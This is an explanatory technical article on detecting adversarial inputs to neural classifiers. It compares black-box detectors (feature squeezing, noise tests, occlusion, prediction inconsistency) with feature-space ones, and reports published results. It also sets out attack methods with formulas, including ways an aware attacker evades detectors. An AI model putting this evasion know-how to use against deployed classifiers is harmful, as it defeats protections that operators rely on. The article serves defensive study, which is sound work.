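# Detecting adversarial inputs: detectors with black-box access to a classifier compared with detectors that read its internal features

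## What is an adversarial input, and how much of the classifier can a detector see?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by what they show or emails by whether they are spam. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The problem predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The term came from Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that small computed changes could fool image-recognition networks.

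It has proved hard to build a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reported that no defence had done so and that researchers had turned to detection instead. Training a classifier on adversarial inputs with their correct labels is now among the more promising defences, but NIST notes that it reduces accuracy. A detector leaves the classifier it protects (the protected classifier) unchanged. It screens each input to that classifier and flags the ones that seem adversarial. Detectors differ in how much of the protected classifier they can read, from nothing to every number the network computes.

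### A panda, and three ways to measure a small change

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They moved every value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A human sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture, reports that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

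In Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, many tiny changes to an input add up to a large effect. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*. Changing each value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε × *m* × *n*, which can be large because *n* is large. With 150,000 input values, weights of about 0.01 and changes of 0.007 (the first two numbers are invented), the sum rises by 10.5, easily enough to change a decision. This calculation is exact only for a linear model, but they argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

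"Slightly" needs a unit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add them up, take the root. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. The three can disagree badly, as two changes to a 28 × 28 greyscale digit of 784 pixels show:

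| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.01 | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Readers need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret a perturbation size. Some researchers use a scale of 0 to 255, where a change of 8 equals about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale used here. No norm perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Text has no pixels, so attackers swap words and try to keep the meaning.

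### From input to label

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones, its activations, which researchers also call features. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

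Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label is simply the class with the highest probability.

A classifier discards information between its earlier layers and its final label. The activations of earlier layers usually hold far more numbers than the logits, which have one per class. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a detector that sees only the probabilities can't recover the overall level of the logits. The label gives only the top class. A detector that receives only labels therefore has less to work with, though whether the lost numbers would help it catch an attack is an empirical question.

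### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a given input, and its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon label, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss: *x′* = *x* + ε · sign(gradient). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps like this and, after any step that goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, moves the result back within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted projected gradient descent 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying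 on gradients alone would do much better.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the logit of a chosen wrong class *t* beat all the others. In the L2 version it minimises

‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · max(largest other logit − logit of *t*, −κ)

where *c* balances the size of the change against success, and κ sets how decisively the wrong class should win. With κ at 0 the input barely crosses into the wrong class; a larger κ gives a high-confidence adversarial input.

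Query-based attacks don't need access to the classifier's gradient. The attacker sends many slightly different inputs and uses the outputs to work out which changes help. NIST separates score-based attacks, which use confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, which use only labels. One score-based method estimates the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel in turn and comparing the two scores, which takes 1,568 queries per estimate for a 28 × 28 image.

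How much a detector's results show depends on the attack used to test it, and the single-step fast gradient sign method is a weak test. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues attacked a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) that was right 89% of the time. The fast gradient sign method cut its accuracy to 14%, and projected gradient descent with the same L∞ limit cut it to under 1%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes the single-step method as understating the worst case, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls projected gradient descent the standard benchmark attack.

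### Black-box to whom?

A black box is a system that people can use but not inspect, and a white box is one they can inspect. In writing about attacks, these terms normally describe the attacker. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

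The defender also has a level of access to the protected classifier, which is independent of the attacker's. A black-box detector uses at most the classifier's inputs and outputs. A feature-space detector reads the classifier's activations, so it needs white-box access.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for altered text, lists what the attacker can do separately from what the defender may use. In its setting, neither side can see inside the classifier. The detector in *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) reads an image classifier's attention maps, the numbers that record how strongly patches of the picture influence one another. This gives the defender white-box access, though the paper tests the detector against both black-box and white-box attacks. ViTGuard therefore works against black-box attacks but is not a black-box detector.

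An attacker can also have more access to the classifier than the detector has. For example, if a company rents an openly published model through a hosting service, its detector sees only the model's answers, while an attacker can download the model and compute gradients.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) use "black-box" in another sense, for an attacker who can see inside the classifier but not the detector.

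### Who can read what

| What the detector reads | What it can work with | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The image or text itself, without consulting the classifier | Anyone who handles the traffic |
| Labels | The winning class, for the input and for altered copies of it | Customer, auditor, owner |
| Probabilities or logits | How confident the classifier is, and how far that moves when the input changes | Owner; customer and auditor if the service returns scores |
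| Log of past queries | Resemblances among inputs that arrived over time | Whoever runs the service; a customer only for its own traffic |
| Activations | Where the input falls among the network's internal features, at any layer | Owner; auditor by agreement; anyone who runs an open model |
| Gradients | How sensitive the output is to each input value | The same people as for activations |

The first four rows are black-box access. Activations and gradients both require an open network, though gradients take an extra backward pass through it.

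A customer of a hosted model typically sends an input and gets back a label, perhaps with a confidence score. With this access, the customer can build only a black-box detector, for instance to screen what its own users upload. The model's owner can read everything in the table, if they choose to store it. An auditor's level of access depends on what the owner grants, which could be an ordinary customer account or a copy of the weights.

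A detector may also be limited in how many times it can query the classifier. Zhu and colleagues point out that some black-box text detectors query it once per word, while theirs uses two queries per input. A detector that reads activations depends on the particular network that produces them. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that if the owner replaces the network, both the number of activations and their distribution may change.

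### What the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker can know the classifier perfectly and have no idea that a detector is running. Carlini and Wagner (2017) therefore sort attackers by what they know of the detector:

- The unaware attacker (zero-knowledge, in their terms) attacks the classifier alone.
- The aware attacker (perfect-knowledge, or adaptive) knows the detector and its parameters, and looks for an input that fools the classifier and passes the detector at once.
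- The attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector usually trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that, hoping the attack will also work on the real detector. It often does, because inputs that fool one network frequently fool another. The term "limited knowledge" is somewhat loosely defined. For Aldahdooh and colleagues, it means that the attacker knows the type of detector and the features it uses, but not its architecture or training data.

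Testing starts with the unaware attacker, the weakest opponent, because a detector that fails against it will also fail against the others. If the detector passes, the aware attacker is next. An attacker with limited knowledge is worth testing only when the aware attacker succeeds and the unaware one does not. Many published evaluations stop after the first step. Aldahdooh and colleagues assume an unaware attacker throughout their experiments, even for attacks they label white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then broke under stronger ones, and it asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks.

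### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those above a threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate as the share of clean inputs that it flags. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the classifier, and the detector flags 600 of those 800, the detection rate is 75%. The 200 failed attempts do not count toward this rate.

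Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two in proportions that depend on the test set. An invented example has two detectors and two test sets. The first set has 9,900 clean inputs and 100 successful adversarial ones, and the second has 100 of each.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy, first test | Accuracy, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
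| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 50% |
| Flags 90% of attacks | 90% | 2% | 97.9% | 94% |

On the first test the useless detector wins. Neither detector has changed between the tests, only the mix of inputs. (What false alarms do at realistic traffic is a matter of running cost.)

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because lowering the detector's threshold raises both. Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-implemented two detectors that caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

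AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, can be computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The mix of clean and adversarial inputs does not affect it. But AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, so a high value can hide poor detection at the thresholds people would use.

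For anyone who plans to run a detector, its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative than its AUC. For example, one detector might score half of all adversarial inputs above every clean input and be unable to tell the other half from clean ones. Another might score half of the clean inputs below every adversarial input and be unable to tell the remaining clean inputs from adversarial ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, the first catches about half of the attacks and the second catches 2%. Sun and colleagues set ViTGuard's thresholds at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

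### Training with adversarial samples or without them

Detectors also differ in the data used to fit them, which is the first distinction in Aldahdooh and colleagues' survey. To fit a supervised detector, the builder generates adversarial inputs with one or more known attacks and trains the detector to separate them from clean inputs. The builder of an unsupervised detector uses only clean data, models what is normal, and sets a threshold, such as the score that 5% of clean inputs exceed.

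A detector trained on adversarial samples can learn what attacks look like, but it may learn features specific to those attacks and miss new ones. A detector trained only on clean data doesn't depend on particular attacks, but it has no information about what attacks look like, so it may flag inputs that are merely unusual.

It is tempting to assume that feature-space detectors need adversarial samples and black-box detectors do not. All four combinations exist in the survey:

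| | Clean and adversarial samples | Clean samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outputs | A small network that learns to separate clean from adversarial logits | A threshold on how far the prediction moves when the image loses colour detail |
| Reads activations | A classifier that uses, among other things, how densely clean data surround an input in feature space | A model of normal activations in each layer, which flags departures |

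A detector from the top right of this table differs from one from the bottom left in both access and training data, so a reader comparing the two cannot tell which made the difference.

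## How can a detector use only the classifier's answers?

Most black-box detectors that query the classifier assume that the label of an adversarial input is less stable than the label of a clean one. Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so the resulting input lies just past the boundary between two classes, and another small change can push it back. A clean photograph of a dog usually lies well inside the region that the classifier labels "dog", so a little blur or noise doesn't change its label. A detector can therefore change the input slightly, run the classifier again and measure how much the answer changes. It can also leave the input alone and compare the answer with that of a different model, whose boundaries lie elsewhere.

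The assumption is weakest when the attacker pushes an input further than misclassification requires. For example, raising the confidence parameter κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack produces a wrong label that is harder to change.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector uses up to three operations, called squeezers, to remove some of this detail, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

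Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a coarser scale. To keep *i* bits, the detector multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. Four bits allow 16 levels, about 0.067 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.42, rounding returns it to 0.40. Rounding can also enlarge a change. Pixels of 0.43 and 0.45 differ by 0.02, but they round to 0.40 and 0.47. For handwritten digits a single bit is enough, because the pixels are nearly all black or white. With one bit, a shift of 0.30 doesn't change the rounded value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80.

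Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, usually 2 × 2, so a single white pixel among dark ones disappears. This works well against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. Rounding barely affects these attacks.

To smooth a patch, non-local means searches a wider area, such as 11 × 11 pixels, for similar patches and replaces the patch with their weighted average. Averaging cancels out noise that differs from patch to patch but preserves edges.

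The detector runs the classifier on the original and on each squeezed copy. It then compares the probability vectors by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Input | Class A | Class B | Class C | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| After bit-depth reduction | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
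| After median smoothing | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| After non-local means | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The distance ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability that moved between classes (70% in the third row). The suspicion score is the largest of the three distances, 1.40. Xu and colleagues take the maximum because an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, and different squeezers undo different attacks. The drawback is that a clean image also gets the score of whichever squeezer damages it most.

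Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceed it. On CIFAR-10 this gave 1.1402, so the detector would flag the example. The threshold depends only on clean data, but adversarial results influenced the choice of squeezers. The team tried several combinations and reported the one that detected the most adversarial examples across all their attacks.

The experiments covered MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10, with up to eleven attacks per dataset and 100 images per attack. Half of the images were used to set the threshold and the other half to measure performance.

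| Dataset | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The thresholds show that feature squeezing has a much harder task with colour photographs than with digits. Squeezing hardly affects the classifier's answer for a clean digit, but for one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty it moves more than half of the probability to other classes. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to match a rival detector, the share of successful attacks that feature squeezing caught fell to 62%.

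Detection also varied greatly by attack. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every successful Carlini-Wagner L2 image but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. It caught 55% of those from the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step and is closely related to projected gradient descent. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two older attacks make changes too large for the squeezers to undo.

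Their measurements support this for the fast gradient sign method, whose average L2 change was about three times that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but not for the basic iterative method. The basic iterative method's changes were smaller, in both L2 and L∞, than those of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, which the detector caught at least 98% of the time. How far the input ends up past the decision boundary may matter more than the size of the change. The basic iterative method keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gains nothing from pushing the input beyond its margin κ.

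### Adding random noise

Squeezers are fixed operations. Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* (2019), use random noise instead. If *c* is the label of input *x*, and *F* gives the classifier's probabilities, their detector adds Gaussian noise η and computes the relative drop in the probability of *c*:

*r* = (*F*(*x*)_c − *F*(*x* + η)_c) / *F*(*x*)_c

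A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 gives *r* = 0.78. The detector repeats this *m* times and summarises the results by 17 percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of five. A support vector machine, a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial images, then computes a suspicion score from these 17 numbers.

Huang and colleagues derive a rule for how much noise to add. They consider a pessimistic case in which the class boundary is a flat surface that passes through the original image, at right angles to the attacker's change. The noise must then undo the whole change, of length *d*. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel also has standard deviation σ along any single direction, so one draw crosses the boundary with probability 1 − Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this probability is at least 1/*m*, the chance that at least one of *m* draws crosses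 is at least 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^m, which always exceeds 63%. With 50 draws, each needs at least a 2% chance of crossing, which holds for changes up to 2.05σ long.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's changes to CIFAR-10 images were about 0.29 long in their tests, so the rule gives a σ of about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and adding noise of that strength to all of them produces a total change about 7.8 long, roughly 27 times the length of the attacker's. Most of the noise points in irrelevant directions. Detecting an attack that stops close to the boundary takes less noise than this worst case, but the calculation shows why the method depends on a classifier that still labels clean images correctly after noise is added.

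With the classifier left unchanged, the detector's AUC against three attacks was between 92.8% and 98.4% on CIFAR-10, and between 86.9% and 91.9% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues then retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy images, which raised the share of Carlini-Wagner images the detector caught from about 77% to 98.7%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Only someone who controls the classifier can retrain it, so the 77% figure is the relevant one for a black-box detector.

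Training the detector can also require more access than running it. The finished detector needs only the classifier's probabilities, but training it requires adversarial images, and the usual attacks for making them need gradients. The builder may therefore need an open copy of the classifier or have to use slower query-based attacks. The training attack doesn't have to match exactly the attack the detector later faces. For example, a detector trained on images made with the basic iterative method still caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images.

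Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also add noise, but their test measures which class gains from it. For an input that the classifier labels *y*, the test measures how noise changes the difference between the logit of each other class *z* and the logit of *y*. Noise shifts these differences somewhat even for clean images, so the test first uses clean data to estimate the usual mean and spread of the shift for each pair of classes. It flags an input if the average shift towards some class *z* is unusually large for that pair.

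To illustrate this, we can reuse the vectors from the squeezing example and treat the second as the classifier's answer under noise. The difference in log-probability between classes B and A goes from ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89 to ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32, a shift of 4.21. If clean images with label A shift by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, this input's shift is 3.7 standard deviations above that average. B, the class that gains most, is a good guess at the original label.

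The method needs only the differences between logits. A detector can calculate these from the probabilities, as in the example, because the unknown constant shared by all the logits cancels out. Heavily rounded probabilities would make the calculation unreliable, particularly for unlikely classes.

### Covering parts of the image

A detector can also remove pieces of the input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, set one input value at a time to zero and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls. This fall is the value's attribution:

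attribution of value *i* = *F*(*x*)_c − *F*(*x* without value *i*)_c

Most attributions are close together on clean images but spread out on adversarial ones. The authors' explanation is that the attack moves the input into an unstable region. The detector measures the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, the range is 0.02 if the middle half of the attributions runs from −0.01 to 0.01, and 0.25 if it runs from −0.10 to 0.15. The detector flags an input as suspect if its range is above the threshold. This version uses only the classifier's output probabilities, but it needs 3,072 extra queries for each CIFAR-10 image.

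Yang and colleagues found that the output-only version works near the decision boundary but fails on high-confidence adversarial images. They extended it to the middle layers, which still showed uncertainty when the final probabilities indicated high confidence. The multi-layer version, ML-LOO, computes the same spread for neurons in those layers and combines the results with a logistic regression trained on adversarial images, which makes it a feature-space detector. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.5% against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack and 84.0% when the attack's confidence varied from image to image. Three other feature-space detectors scored between 62% and 65% on the varied attack. None of these numbers are evidence for the output-only version.

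Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, cover larger areas. They slide a dark square across the image and compute the entropy of the classifier's probabilities at each position, then average over the *n* positions:

SMCE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* log₂ *pᵢⱼ* )

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of class *j* when the square is at position *i*, and SMCE stands for sliding mask confidence entropy. SMCE is 0 if the classifier is certain at every position, and at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, with ten classes. The default threshold of 0.1 is strict, because even a prediction of 98% for one class and 2% for another has an entropy of 0.14.

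SMCE measures the classifier's average uncertainty across positions of the square, not whether its answer changes as the square moves. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 when the square covers the left half of the image and "dog" a probability of 1 when it covers the right half. The label depends entirely on the square, yet the average entropy is zero because the entropy is zero at every position. A clean image gets a high score if the classifier is mildly uncertain wherever the square lies. The method therefore relies on a classifier that is very confident on clean images. With a 7 × 7 square and a classifier that was 96% accurate, detection accuracy across ten attacks ranged from 62.5% to 96%. With an 80.8% accurate classifier of the same design, it ranged from 52% to 78%.

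The reported precision and recall imply that each attack was tested on 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so chance is 50%. They also imply the false-positive rates. For an attack that changes a few influential pixels, the detector caught 97% of adversarial images and flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 75% and flagged 23% for projected gradient descent, and caught 81% and flagged 56% for the basic iterative method. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which an operator can't do, so performance in use would probably be worse.

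### When the wrong label is the stable one

Several of these detectors do poorly against iterative attacks, which can break the assumption the detectors share. In *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) retested feature squeezing on ImageNet against projected gradient descent. The detector's AUC was 91.5% when the attack took two steps with an L∞ limit of 1/255, and 24.5% when it took ten steps with a limit of 8/255.

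An AUC this far below chance means that squeezing usually changed the classifier's answer less for an adversarial image than for a clean one. The attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that their wrong labels were more stable than the correct labels of clean images. Huang and colleagues had found a milder reversal, with feature squeezing reaching an AUC of 46.1% against the basic iterative method on ImageNet.

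Flagging unusually stable inputs as well would not be an easy fix, because many clean images are also very stable under squeezing. Another option is to use a second model, because an input can lie deep inside the wrong region of one network and still be on the correct side of another's boundary.

### The Prediction Inconsistency Detector

Han and colleagues build their Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) on this idea. It works in three steps:

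1. The protected classifier labels the input. Call the label *y*.
2. An auxiliary model, which knows the same classes, processes the same input and gives a probability *g_y* for that label.
3. The suspicion score is 1 − *g_y*, and the detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

If the protected classifier's label is "aeroplane" and the auxiliary model gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If the auxiliary model gives it 0.02, the score is 0.98. The auxiliary model only has to give the wrong class a low probability, even if it can't identify the true one. Setting the threshold requires only clean inputs.

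The auxiliary model must differ enough from the protected one, because adversarial inputs often transfer between similar networks. In a preliminary experiment, Han and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images that an attack had caused VGG19, a convolutional network, to label "aeroplane". Another ordinary convolutional network also gave that label a high probability. Three other models gave it a low probability: a convolutional network trained on adversarial images, a vision transformer (ViT-L/16, which compares patches of an image), and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The transformer separated clean from adversarial images best and became the default auxiliary model.

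The main evaluation used seven attacks in ten settings. Three were white-box: projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary. Three were black-box. Square uses the classifier's scores, the Triangle Attack uses only its labels, and VNI-FGSM computes its changes on a substitute network. The seventh, AutoAttack, combines several white-box attacks with Square. Han and colleagues protected VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and a network called ResNet50 on ImageNet, each trained once in the ordinary way and once on adversarial images (adversarial training). The AUCs, in per cent, were:

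| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 99.81 | 99.87 | 98.45 | 95.98 |
| Projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 98.54 | 99.68 | 98.54 | 96.17 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 99.85 | 99.88 | 98.74 | 98.20 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 98.71 | 99.69 | 98.90 | 97.83 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 99.93 | 99.91 | 98.17 | 97.23 |
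| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | 99.45 | 99.90 | 98.20 | 97.11 |
| DeepFool | 99.86 | 99.55 | 98.36 | 98.06 |
| Square | 99.88 | 99.82 | 97.80 | 96.90 |
| Triangle Attack | 99.85 | 99.82 | 97.80 | 98.34 |
| VNI-FGSM | 97.02 | 94.90 | 98.11 | 92.23 |
| Average | 99.29 | 99.30 | 98.31 | 96.81 |

The larger limit of 8/255, which reversed feature squeezing's results on ImageNet, makes little difference here. VNI-FGSM gives the lowest result in three of the four columns, which fits the explanation because that attack is designed to transfer to other networks. An attacker who knows about the detector can target both models at once, which cuts the AUC on CIFAR-10 to 58% with ordinary training.

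Han and colleagues also tried three scores that use the protected classifier's probabilities as well as its label. When the classifier had ordinary training on CIFAR-10, these three and the label-only score all averaged between 98.6% and 99.3%. When it had adversarial training, the label-only score stayed at 99.3%, but the score based on the L1 distance between the classifier's and the auxiliary model's full probability vectors fell to 78.9%. Adversarial training makes a classifier less confident, so its probabilities differ from the auxiliary model's even on clean images.

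The averages near 99% probably overstate how well PID would do on ordinary traffic. Han and colleagues attacked only images that the protected classifier labelled correctly, and AUCs this high suggest that the clean set also excluded images it mislabelled. Ordinary traffic would include them. The transformer labels 98.35% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.21% for the ordinary VGG19 and 74.19% for the one with adversarial training. The transformer must therefore disagree with the ordinary VGG19 on at least 6% of clean images and with the adversarially trained one on at least 24%, and many of those images would get high scores. Flagging them may help an operator catch wrong labels, but they would still be false alarms about an attack. Keeping these false alarms below 5% of all clean traffic could require a threshold that lets many attacks through.

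The accuracy gap also raises the question of why the operator doesn't use the transformer as the classifier. But much of PID's success comes from the difference between the two models, and not only from the second model being better. With an auxiliary network that was 83.44% accurate, well below the ordinary VGG19, the average AUC was still 95.14%.

Training an auxiliary model requires labelled data for the same classes, which a customer of a hosted service may not have. Such a customer can use CLIP instead, which needs no further training. It averaged about 98% on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 95% on ImageNet.

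### What breaks when the service returns only labels

| Method | Needs from the protected classifier | Adversarial training samples | With labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Probabilities | No | Can check only whether the label changes |
| Random perturbations | Probability of the first label | Yes | Can count label changes among noisy copies |
| *The Odds are Odd* | Logit differences, or precise probabilities | No | Can count changes, but misses shifts that leave the label intact |
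| Leave-one-out spread (output-only version) | Probability of the first label | No | Almost every attribution is zero |
| Occlusion entropy (SMCE) | Probabilities | No, but the tests tuned its threshold on them | The score is always zero |
| PID | Label | No | Works unchanged |

Feature squeezing still works with labels alone, but less precisely. A label amounts to a probability vector with a single 1 in it, so the L1 distance between the outputs for the original and squeezed images is either 0 or 2, and adjusting the threshold between those values has no effect. The false-positive rate becomes the share of clean images whose label changes under squeezing, and Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures give a lower bound for it. On CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median smoothing reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so it changed at least 5.5% of labels. An operator can lower this rate only by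 choosing a gentler squeezer. The same smoothing raised accuracy on adversarial images from 2% to 77%, so it changed at least 75% of their labels, and a label-only detector would still catch most of these attacks.

Noise tests also lose information when the classifier returns only labels. A detector can still count how many of fifty noisy copies keep the original label, which is close to what Huang and colleagues' derivation describes. But the count doesn't reflect a drop in the label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 if the label stays the same.

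The leave-one-out spread has no such fallback. Covering a single pixel value rarely changes the label, and the interquartile range stays at zero unless about a quarter of the 3,072 coverings change it. Occlusion entropy fails because a single label has no entropy. A detector could count how often the label changes as the square moves, but Li and colleagues tested a different score.

Services can also return rounded probabilities, and how much this affects a detector depends on its threshold. Rounding to two decimal places would hardly affect feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 1.14. It would matter more on MNIST, where the threshold of 0.0029 is smaller than the rounding step of 0.01.

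## Can a detector work without consulting the classifier at all?

Some detectors never send the input to the protected classifier. They analyze the input directly or run it through a different network, so they work whether the classifier returns probabilities, labels or nothing. This approach assumes that natural images share certain regularities and that adversarial changes disturb them in ways any good model of natural images can detect. Its main weakness is that it ignores the label the classifier will give.

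### Statistics of natural scenes

One way to look for such traces is to compare each pixel with its surroundings. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, compute a normalised value for each pixel *I*:

(*I* − μ) / (σ + *c*)

Here μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of the 7 × 7 window around the pixel, and *c* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a clean photograph, a histogram of these values is roughly bell-shaped, and attacks change that shape.

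Dividing by σ makes the test most sensitive in smooth areas. Suppose a patch of sky has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the fast gradient sign method moves each pixel up or down by 0.03. The standard deviation rises to about 0.03, and the normalised values now cluster near +1 and −1 instead of around 0. In a patch of gravel with a standard deviation of 0.20, the same attack shifts each normalised value by only about 0.15.

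The detector describes the histogram with two numbers, its shape and its variance. It then multiplies each normalised value by its neighbour's in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and describes each set of products with four numbers: the mean, the shape and a separate variance for each side. A support vector machine learns to separate clean from adversarial images using the resulting 18 numbers per image.

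Kherchouche and colleagues trained a separate detector for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 altered by projected gradient descent for each. The detectors caught every successful attack by the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner, except for 2% of the Carlini-Wagner images on Tiny-ImageNet. False-positive rates were between 1.9% and 2.3%. The Carlini-Wagner attacks used a κ of 20 or 50, which requires larger changes than misclassification alone, so the results don't show how well the detectors catch attacks that make the smallest changes.

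*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) takes the same approach with different features, training a support vector machine on pairs of clean and adversarial images.

### Reconstruction error

A detector can also learn the regularities of clean images from data, without adversarial samples. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Because it learns from clean images only, it should reproduce these well and altered images less well. The suspicion score is the distance between the image *x* and its reconstruction *ae*(*x*):

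*E*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *ae*(*x*)‖

Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs each pixel of a clean image with an error of about 0.010, and the detector flags images whose error exceeds 0.015. If an attack shifts every pixel by 0.03 and the autoencoder removes the shift, the error is about 0.03 and the detector flags the image. A shift of 0.003 would probably pass, as would a large shift that the autoencoder reproduced.

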